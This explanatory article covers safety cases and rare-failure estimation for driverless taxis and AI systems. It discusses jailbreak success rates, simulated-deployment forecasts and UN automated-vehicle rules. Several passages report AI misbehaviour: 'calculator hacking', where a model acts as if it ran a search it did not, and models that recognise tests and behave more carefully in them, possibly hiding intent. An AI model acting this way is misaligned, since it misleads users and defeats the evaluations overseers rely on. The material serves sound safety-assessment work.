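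Wang and colleagues apply this to a population of users in which a fraction *η* is hostile. They multiply *η* by the success rate of attacks and assume that other users get practically no harmful answers. If 1 user in 1,000 is hostile and a tenth of attacks succeed, the model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000.

The researchers first tested SCARCE on a classifier of handwritten digits with a known failure rate of 0.40%. Ordinary subset simulation estimated 0.96%, and SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that method's. For attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were uncertain by about ±28%, so the real error could be much larger. For another style of attack, the error was about 42%. Recalculating the correction with labelled examples of that style reduced the error to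 2.9%.

These failures were rare mainly because few users were hostile. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, a rate that a developer could measure directly. At a success rate of 10%, about 900 attempts give a standard error of a tenth of the estimate, and the developer can then multiply the estimate by the same *η*. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well SCARCE would estimate a failure that is rare even among attacks. It also doesn't establish *η* for any real service, even though the final estimate is proportional to *η*.

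SCARCE also guarantees, with 95% confidence, that its estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, provided the estimates at each step are not biased upwards. This limits overestimation, but a safety case needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability.

### Comparing predictions with what happened after release

OpenAI has compared forecast failure rates with those in actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a user message. They had the new model write the next reply, and a grading model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same grading model to the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

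Across 60 comparisons, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast of no change could also correlate strongly, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at the observed rates, and compared them with a no-change forecast. The simulation was closer to the observed rate in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. It did better where the rate changed by at least half, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 categories.

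The simulation's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in actual use was 35.2. A team relying on that prediction, with a limit of 10 per 100,000, would have approved the release and then had more than three times as many cases as the limit allowed. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. They calculate that without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

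The graders are the test oracle, so if they miss a kind of misbehaviour both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate.

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were within a factor of about three on average, accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones. Their sample of 100,000 conversations had a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure that occurs 3 times in 100,000.

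Neither source of conversations can reliably reveal very rare failures. A million simulated replies would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could estimate the rates of such failures with a form of importance sampling. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulated deployment as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

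### Agents that act through tools

An AI agent carries out a task by calling software tools, which let it edit files or send network requests, and it may make hundreds of calls in one task. If each call had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing damage, a task with 300 calls would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of doing damage. The calls also depend on one another, since deleting the wrong file can affect every later call that uses it.

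Chat records are poor predictors of these failures. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, the prediction errors for the six categories most relevant to agents were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems would be more realistic, but it could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. They gave this model the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to identify the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the share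 was 11.6%. This suggests that the simulation looks real to a similar model, but does not show that it reproduces every tool failure that might lead an agent to do damage.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a possible safety case for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. The top claim in this sketch is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million.

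That limit is too low to verify by counting failures. At a billion requests a day, it allows one such event per 4 billion billion requests, and the zero-failure bound would require 30 million years of operation without one. The sketch therefore relies on an inability argument, that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts define capabilities that the model must not have, and the evidence consists of capability tests, a red-team report and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's capabilities. None of this measures how often the model misbehaves. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

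An inability argument fails once a model has the dangerous capability. The developer then has to argue that safeguards prevent misuse of the capability or that the model will not use it to cause harm, and failure rates become relevant. To apply the taxi team's formula to misuse, the developer would need the number of hostile requests, the share that get past the safeguards, and the probability that a useful answer leads to a catastrophe. Elicitation probabilities and SCARCE address the second. There are few or no past cases from which to estimate the third, so it will probably remain a matter of expert judgement.

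In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include statistical reasoning and operational data among the kinds of support a safety case can use. When there is no correct answer to test against, they describe comparative claims, such as that a model is no worse than the system it replaces. They also warn that a supplier may update a model without notice. If the pharmacy's developers measured a failure rate in March and the supplier changes the model in April, the rate in their safety case is for a version of the product that customers no longer use.

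### People who adapt and models that recognise tests

A harmful request can become more common because a system has failed to handle it, unlike a physical hazard such as a flood. People who get a refusal try something else, and they can share whatever works. A request that made up one in 10 million requests last week may be a thousand times as common this week, even though the model has not changed. Even without adapting, someone who repeats a request that elicits a harmful output with probability 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts.

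Jones and colleagues forecast misuse only by people who do not adapt. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the attacking model revises its requests over 20 turns but follows a single known strategy. A failure rate measured against known attacks therefore holds only until someone finds a better attack. The developers need to watch for new attacks while the system is in service and decide in advance when to suspend the claim, as the taxi team does for new types of situation.

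Models can also distinguish many tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. The simulated conversations came much closer, within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures of test awareness. A model that recognises a test when asked may not do so unprompted or behave differently because of it. But its written reasoning may be incomplete, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models might reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

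Confidence intervals do not account for a model that recognises tests and behaves more carefully in them. Suppose the pharmacy assistant recognised 99% of its tests and was careful only in those. If it passed 100,000 tests, the developers would report an upper bound of 3 dangerous answers in 100,000. But only 1,000 of the tests would reflect how it treats customers, so the correct bound would be 3 in 1,000. If it recognised every test, more tests of the same kind would not improve the bound.

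## Putting the argument together and judging it

When the taxi team writes its safety case, it has fleet records, simulation results, track tests, a proof about part of the monitor and a log of surprises. None of these alone shows that the taxis cause at most one fatal collision per 100 million miles. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, therefore asks for an argument that the evidence, taken together, is complete enough to support the claims. An assessor who did not work on the taxis then looks for flaws in that argument.

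### Matching evidence to claims

Good evidence can be attached to the wrong kind of claim. For example, a proof that the monitor compares two distances correctly does not support a claim about how often it detects people.

| Kind of claim | Evidence that can support it | What is not enough alone | First question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of harm | Enough miles in service on the same release | A clean record over a short distance | How likely was this record if the claim is false? |
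| How often a situation occurs | Fleet logs that people have reviewed, accident and weather records | Logs from the system's own detector | Would the logs include cases the car missed? |
| Failure probability in a known situation | Simulation at known frequencies, checked against track tests | A count of failures found and fixed | How did the team choose the scenarios? |
| Behaviour that varies between runs | Repeated runs with the variation found in service | Passes with one fixed random seed | What differed between the runs? |
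| A monitor catches failures | Its miss rate on the driving system's own failures | Its average accuracy | Which release produced those failures? |
| A simple component has no design fault | Formal proof, exhaustive tests, code analysis | Failure-free operation | What does the proof assume? |
| Few unforeseen situations remain | The rate of new event types, release in stages | Full coverage of a catalogue | Who decides what counts as new? |
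| A repair removed the cause | Tests in places and variants not used to develop it | A pass in the original test | Has anything similar happened since? |
| A language model rarely gives harmful answers | Simulated deployment, followed by checks in service | A benchmark score | Could the model tell that it was being tested? |

### The taxi argument from top to bottom

The taxi service's limit equals ten fatal collisions per billion miles. Suppose the team allows one for people lying in the lane, one for the monitor's needless stops, one for unlisted situations and seven for everything else. If each part stays within its share and the taxis stay within their ODD, the service meets its limit. The argument then depends on ten claims.

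For each claim, the assessor looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons the claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. The table gives one example for each claim.

| | Claim | Main evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The taxis stay within their ODD | Map controls and trip logs | Taxis use excluded roads when others close |
| 2 | They meet someone lying in the lane at most once per million miles | Reviewed fleet logs | The detector never logged people it did not recognise |
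| 3 | The driving system fails in at most 1 of 100 such encounters | Simulation and paired track tests | No test included reflective clothing |
| 4 | The monitor misses at most 1 in 10 of these failures | Simulated failures replayed with the monitor | The failures came from release 6 |
| 5 | The fallback prevents an impact after at least 19 of 20 correct alarms | Proof of the distance check, brake tests | The brake tests used an empty taxi |
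| 6 | At most half of the impacts are fatal | Injury data by impact speed | The data describe people who were standing |
| 7 | Needless stops cause at most one death per billion miles | False alarm rate, data on rear-end collisions | The data contain few motorcyclists |
| 8 | Other listed situations cause at most seven | A similar argument for each situation | Some encounters belong to no situation's budget |
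| 9 | Unlisted situations cause at most one | Rate of new event types, outcomes of first encounters | The log covers only summer |
| 10 | Older evidence still applies to release 7 | Analysis of changes, repeated tests | Retraining made the detector worse at something |

Claims 2 to 6 are consistent, but the margin is small. At the limits in claims 3 to 5, there are 1.45 impacts per 1,000 encounters. If half of these kill someone, the rate is about 0.73 deaths per 1,000, below the limit of 1. But if more than 69% of impacts are fatal, the taxis exceed the limit. The whole branch depends on claim 6, the assumption about injuries, so the assessor should examine it as closely as the detector tests.

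Claims 7 and 9 fail on the figures the team already has. Needless stops would kill 14 people per billion miles, so the team would have to make them 14 times rarer or less dangerous. For unlisted situations, the upper bound from the team's log is 40 times too high. Because all ten claims have to hold, the assessor has to reject the top claim, even if the brake tests are excellent.

The team could instead propose a small trial with a different claim. In its first million miles, the fleet would meet about four new types of situation. Even if 1 in 100 were fatal, the upper bound from the log, the expected number of deaths from them would be 0.04. A regulator might accept that if the trial had a stopping rule. But the same assumption gives four deaths per 100 million miles, four times the limit for the entire service, so approving the trial would not support the original claim.

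### How an assessor can test the argument

In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute sorted defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. If a taxi hits every mannequin in a reflective jacket, the claim itself is in doubt. If the track clock ran slow, the evidence is unreliable. If every test took place on a dry road, the results may be accurate but don't show how the taxi behaves on wet roads. An assessor who checks only the test records will find the slow clock but miss the lack of wet-road tests.

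To look for such gaps, the assessor can pick a number in the summary, trace it to the raw data and recalculate it. The assessor may find that somebody excluded runs or used an older release. Reading the case from top to bottom is a poor way to find these problems, because a well-written argument leads the reader from each claim to the evidence its writers had in mind.

Another useful test is to take a real incident from another company and ask which claim it would have contradicted. When a power cut left Waymo's cars blocking streets in San Francisco, they could have caused harm without a collision. If the taxis blocked an ambulance and its patient died, this would contradict none of the ten claims, because the team's definition of failure covers only collisions. The assessor has then found a missing hazard that more evidence for the existing claims would not reveal.

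The assessor should also read the defeaters that the team has already closed. New evidence or a design change can resolve a doubt, but a statement that engineers consider it unlikely is usually not enough.

### How confidence is lost

Even if the team could support each of the ten claims at 95% confidence, it could not support their combination at 95%. Each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong. In the worst case, no two claims are wrong together, so these chances add up to 50%, and the team can guarantee only 50% confidence that all ten claims hold. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

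| Number of claims, each at 95% | Joint confidence guaranteed | Joint confidence if doubts are independent | Confidence each claim needs to guarantee 95% jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 85% | 86% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 99.75% |

To guarantee 95% confidence in ten claims together, the team therefore needs 99.5% confidence in each. For a zero-failure bound, the amount of testing required rises from 3 divided by the limit to 5.3 divided by the limit, an increase of 77%. The required number of encounters without an impact rises from 1,500 to about 2,650.

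The team can save effort by allowing more doubt in claims that are hard to test, such as how the vehicle responds to a person lying in the road, and less in claims that are easy to test, such as braking. If nine of ten claims each reach 99.9% confidence, the tenth needs only 95.9% to keep overall confidence at 95%. When two separate bodies of evidence support the same claim and either would be enough, the second can raise confidence in the claim but not lower it. Two that each give 90% confidence would give 99% together if their faults were independent, but the team can guarantee only 90%, since both may rely on the same faulty map or simulator.

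### Numerical confidence or the removal of doubts

This arithmetic works only if each claim has a meaningful number. The team can calculate one from 1,500 track encounters. For the claim that the hazard analysis overlooked nothing important, "95%" is an engineer's opinion, but the calculation gives it the same weight as a measurement. The team also cannot multiply a test's confidence level by an engineer's degree of belief without first using a prior to convert the test result into a probability.

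Supporters of numerical confidence can reply that someone has to decide whether to release the taxis anyway. Without numbers, ten small doubts may each look harmless, and nobody notices that they add up. Numbers also show where more testing would help most. But in 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and found little evidence that any of them gave trustworthy results in practice. They constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible answers.

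The alternative is to list the doubts, called defeaters, and remove them one at a time. Each defeater gives the engineers a specific task, such as repeating the brake tests with a full taxi, and an outsider can check whether they did it. Goodenough and colleagues express progress as the number of doubts removed out of the number identified. This fraction is a useful record of work but a poor measure of safety, because a team that has removed nine defeaters out of ten may have left the most important one, perhaps that the detector cannot see people lying down. The team could also raise the fraction by adding trivial doubts that are easy to remove, and the fraction leaves out any doubts that nobody has identified.

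Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby combine the two in an approach called Assurance 2.0. The argument must first withstand every credible doubt, except minor ones whose risk the team openly accepts. The team considers assigning probabilities only after that. This order makes sense for the taxi service because a calculated confidence of 97% would be worthless while the ambulance problem is missing from the argument. Once the structure is sound, the team needs the numbers, because "no known doubts remain" is consistent with either one death per 100 million miles or one per 10 million.

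### Standards and guidance

Five documents cover most of what the taxi team has to argue. None sets a failure rate, mileage or number of repeated runs that is enough for every system.

| Document | Covers | Requirements that bear on rare or variable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| SACE (University of York, 2026) | The whole autonomous system | Identify hazardous scenarios, and argue separately for safety inside and outside the operating context |
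| AMLAS (University of York, 2021) | A trained component | Derive performance and robustness requirements from the system's hazards, verify them on separate data, and test the component again once installed |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The safety case for an autonomous product | Address a long list of topics, track safety indicators in service, and obtain an independent assessment |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault | Set acceptance criteria, test known hazardous scenarios, and show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough |
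| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | Argue that the component meets its safety requirements, control the quality of its data, and monitor it after release |

The documents complement one another. AMLAS would help the taxi team with the person detector, for instance, while SACE covers what happens when the detector is used in snow. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety, so a team can address every topic and still have weak evidence for most of them.

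Robustness requirements come closest to dealing with variation between runs, since small changes in the image cause much of that variation on the road. But a team still has to calculate for itself how many scenarios and repeats it needs. Conforming to all five documents would show that the taxi team had considered the right subjects, but it would not change the support for claims 7 and 9.

### The UN rules and when they take effect

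On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two instruments with largely parallel technical content, global technical regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They belong to different treaties, which is partly why people confuse their dates.

| | GTR No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| How it reaches manufacturers | Each country puts it into national law | Authorities approve vehicle types, and other parties applying the regulation recognise the approvals |
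| Position in early December 2026 | Established by the vote in June | Still a draft under the treaty |
| Next date | Depends on each country | Adoption and entry into force around 30 January 2027, unless too many parties object |

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said in June that the regulation would enter into force in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. For Regulation No. 185, the authoritative source is the treaty notice of 30 July, in which the United Nations (2026) calls the regulation a draft and gives the parties six months to object. If more than one-fifth of them object, it fails. Otherwise it is adopted and enters into force on the same day, although a party that agrees to it can choose not to apply it from that date.

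The GTR has no such waiting period, but it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA explained the procedure in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (January 2026). A vote establishes the regulation, and each country then begins its own process for incorporating all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing.

### What manufacturers have to show

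Japan's co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026, a record of UN regulatory papers and meetings). The manufacturer has to show, in a safety case that the relevant authority can review, that its vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The safety case has to cover the entire driving task and use evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026).

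According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment to the GTR requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This matches the earlier advice to validate a simulator separately for each use, and it gives an assessor something to check. If the taxi team's tools cannot model wet clothing at night, the team needs other evidence that its system can detect pedestrians in those conditions. The team also needs a bound on the failures that the simulator misses, because listing a limitation does not measure the error it causes.

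The authority can run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's results. Draft guidance on Regulation No. 185, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, says the assessor may choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case. The tests can be virtual if the tools are suitable, and can be run inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. Tests outside the ODD are especially useful because they can show whether the car detects that the ODD's conditions no longer hold.

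Such tests are better at exposing a misleading safety case than at finding rare failures. If the taxi team had misreported one result in ten, an assessor who repeated 30 of its scenarios, chosen at random, would have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported result. But a taxi that hit 1 in 100 people lying in the lane, five times the permitted rate, would have a 74% chance of passing 30 independent encounters.

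Failures that the tests miss should appear in service. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* lists reporting critical and significant occurrences among the manufacturer's duties. Vehicles must also store data, and the final GTR amendments require them to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Investigators could use these images to see whether a pedestrian was visible. To find out why the planner chose its path, they would also need the messages passed between the software modules.

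Regulators are still working out which early signs of danger to track. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, in research the European Commission presented in October, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a ranking accuracy of 88%, compared with 83% for time to collision. The data included 1,402 crashes but came from human drivers, so short distances may be a weaker warning sign for a driverless car that follows closely but reacts fast.

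### Criticisms of the UN rules

The rules contain no measurable benchmark for a competent and careful driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft GTR avoids a single bright-line performance metric. The German trade magazine Autohaus calls the demands on driving ability modest in *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*.

Draft guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs lets the manufacturer choose whether to compare its system with a model of a reference driver or judge the system's behaviour directly. The manufacturer has to explain its choice, but the guidance doesn't presume that any approach is better than another. That choice can decide the result. A car that avoided 85% of Xiao and colleagues' simulated urban collisions would do better than one of their three driver models and worse than the other two.

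The main reply is that no single number would suit every vehicle. A delivery pod, a city taxi and a motorway lorry face different dangers, and no manufacturer can demonstrate a fatality rate by driving before release. Results on a fixed set of tests would be easier to measure, but developers could tune their software to pass them. Similar reasons may explain why AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft's preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements. These are good arguments against one universal number, but they do not justify letting a manufacturer choose its own benchmark after seeing its results. The authority could prevent that by fixing the benchmark with the manufacturer before the final tests.

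A second criticism is that the manufacturer writes the claims, chooses the benchmark and runs most of the tests. ETSC objected to the draft EU rules on similar grounds. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority has to examine the case before the vehicle type can be sold on that basis. The United States has no such approval step, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. If it adopted the GTR without adding a review, a safety case could be no more than the manufacturer's own assurance.

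Audits, confirmatory tests and in-service reports are real checks on a manufacturer's honesty, but even the version with type approval has gaps. In September, Britain submitted a list of inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The list includes requirements with no specific assessment provision and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Unless the authority fills those gaps itself, a manufacturer could meet the unassessed requirements on paper without anyone checking.

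Guidance could help authorities apply the rules consistently, but the forum may not adopt it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation No. 185 could therefore be in force for a month or more before the guidance is final.

The wording also leaves room for dispute about what counts as harm. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviours among the things a car may encounter, and the experts postponed the question of the definition.

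Regulators are also considering variable behaviour. In October, Japan proposed examining end-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task, because their decisions are hard to reproduce and explain after an accident. This could lead to special requirements, though final drafts of the next amendments are not due until January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the 2026 rules as the beginning of a framework and not definitive validation of the technology.

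### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a careful and competent human driver as its benchmark, which is nearly the same as the one in the UN rules. The government planned to have the full scheme running in 2027. In the UN talks, Britain has concentrated on making the rules workable. Besides its list of gaps, it suggested considering requirements for how a car should perform when expected remote support does not arrive, which was the weak point in the San Francisco power cut.

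China helped write the GTR, as People's Daily Online's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports. It has not joined the 1958 Agreement, so it needs its own national rule. Its representative told UN colleagues in January that the Chinese regulation follows the GTR draft but adds more detailed provisions. Detailed provisions make it easier to compare manufacturers, but they cover only the situations their writers thought of.

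The United States voted for the package in June but has not made a safety case compulsory. NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. It has also begun work on binding performance requirements, which must be objective under US law, as it notes in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

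It could be difficult to write an objective test for behaviour that varies. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a US appeals court held that compliance tests must be capable of producing "identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". A driverless car may brake for a mannequin in one run and hit it in the next. NHTSA could set a maximum number of failures in a batch of runs, but a car with a failure rate near the limit would still pass some batches and fail others. It may be easier to write objective tests for brakes, fallbacks and common manoeuvres, and leave rare failures to other methods.

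For now, much of the checking of automated vehicles in the United States happens after release. Between June and December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA under its crash reporting order. The order also covers driver assistance systems. From June 2025 to July 2026, the agency's contacts with companies about reports under the order contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Reporting can lead to action, but a recall can correct a failure only after it has appeared on the road.

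### Recurring faults of weak cases

An assessor can spot many weak arguments before examining the engineering, because they leave traces in the document.

| Fault | How it shows in the safety case |
|---|---|
| A claim that no result could contradict | Words such as "robust" or "acceptable", with no unit, limit or conditions |
| Evidence for a different system | Test reports name another release, sensor or city, and no section justifies using them |
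| A limit chosen after the result | The limit changed after the final test, or sits just above the measured rate |
| Effort presented as safety | Totals of miles, scenarios or repaired faults, with no failure rate |
| Assumed independence | Small probabilities multiplied together, with no count of joint failures |
| Failures explained away | A long list of excluded runs marked "not reproducible" or "already fixed" |
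| An average that hides a group | One overall figure, with no results for night, rain or types of clothing |
| Doubts closed without an answer | Defeaters marked "resolved" with no new test or design change |
| A case that nobody maintains | No thresholds for suspending a claim, and no entries since release |

Any of these can have an innocent explanation. A limit may sit near the measured rate by chance, and a test bench can break. The assessor should ask for evidence that would settle the matter, such as a record of when the team set the limit or the log of the broken bench.

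People sometimes approve a safety case despite obvious signs that it is flawed. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. About 40% of the hazards had been left open and another 30% unclassified. He traced much of the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod, which had flown for decades, was safe anyway.
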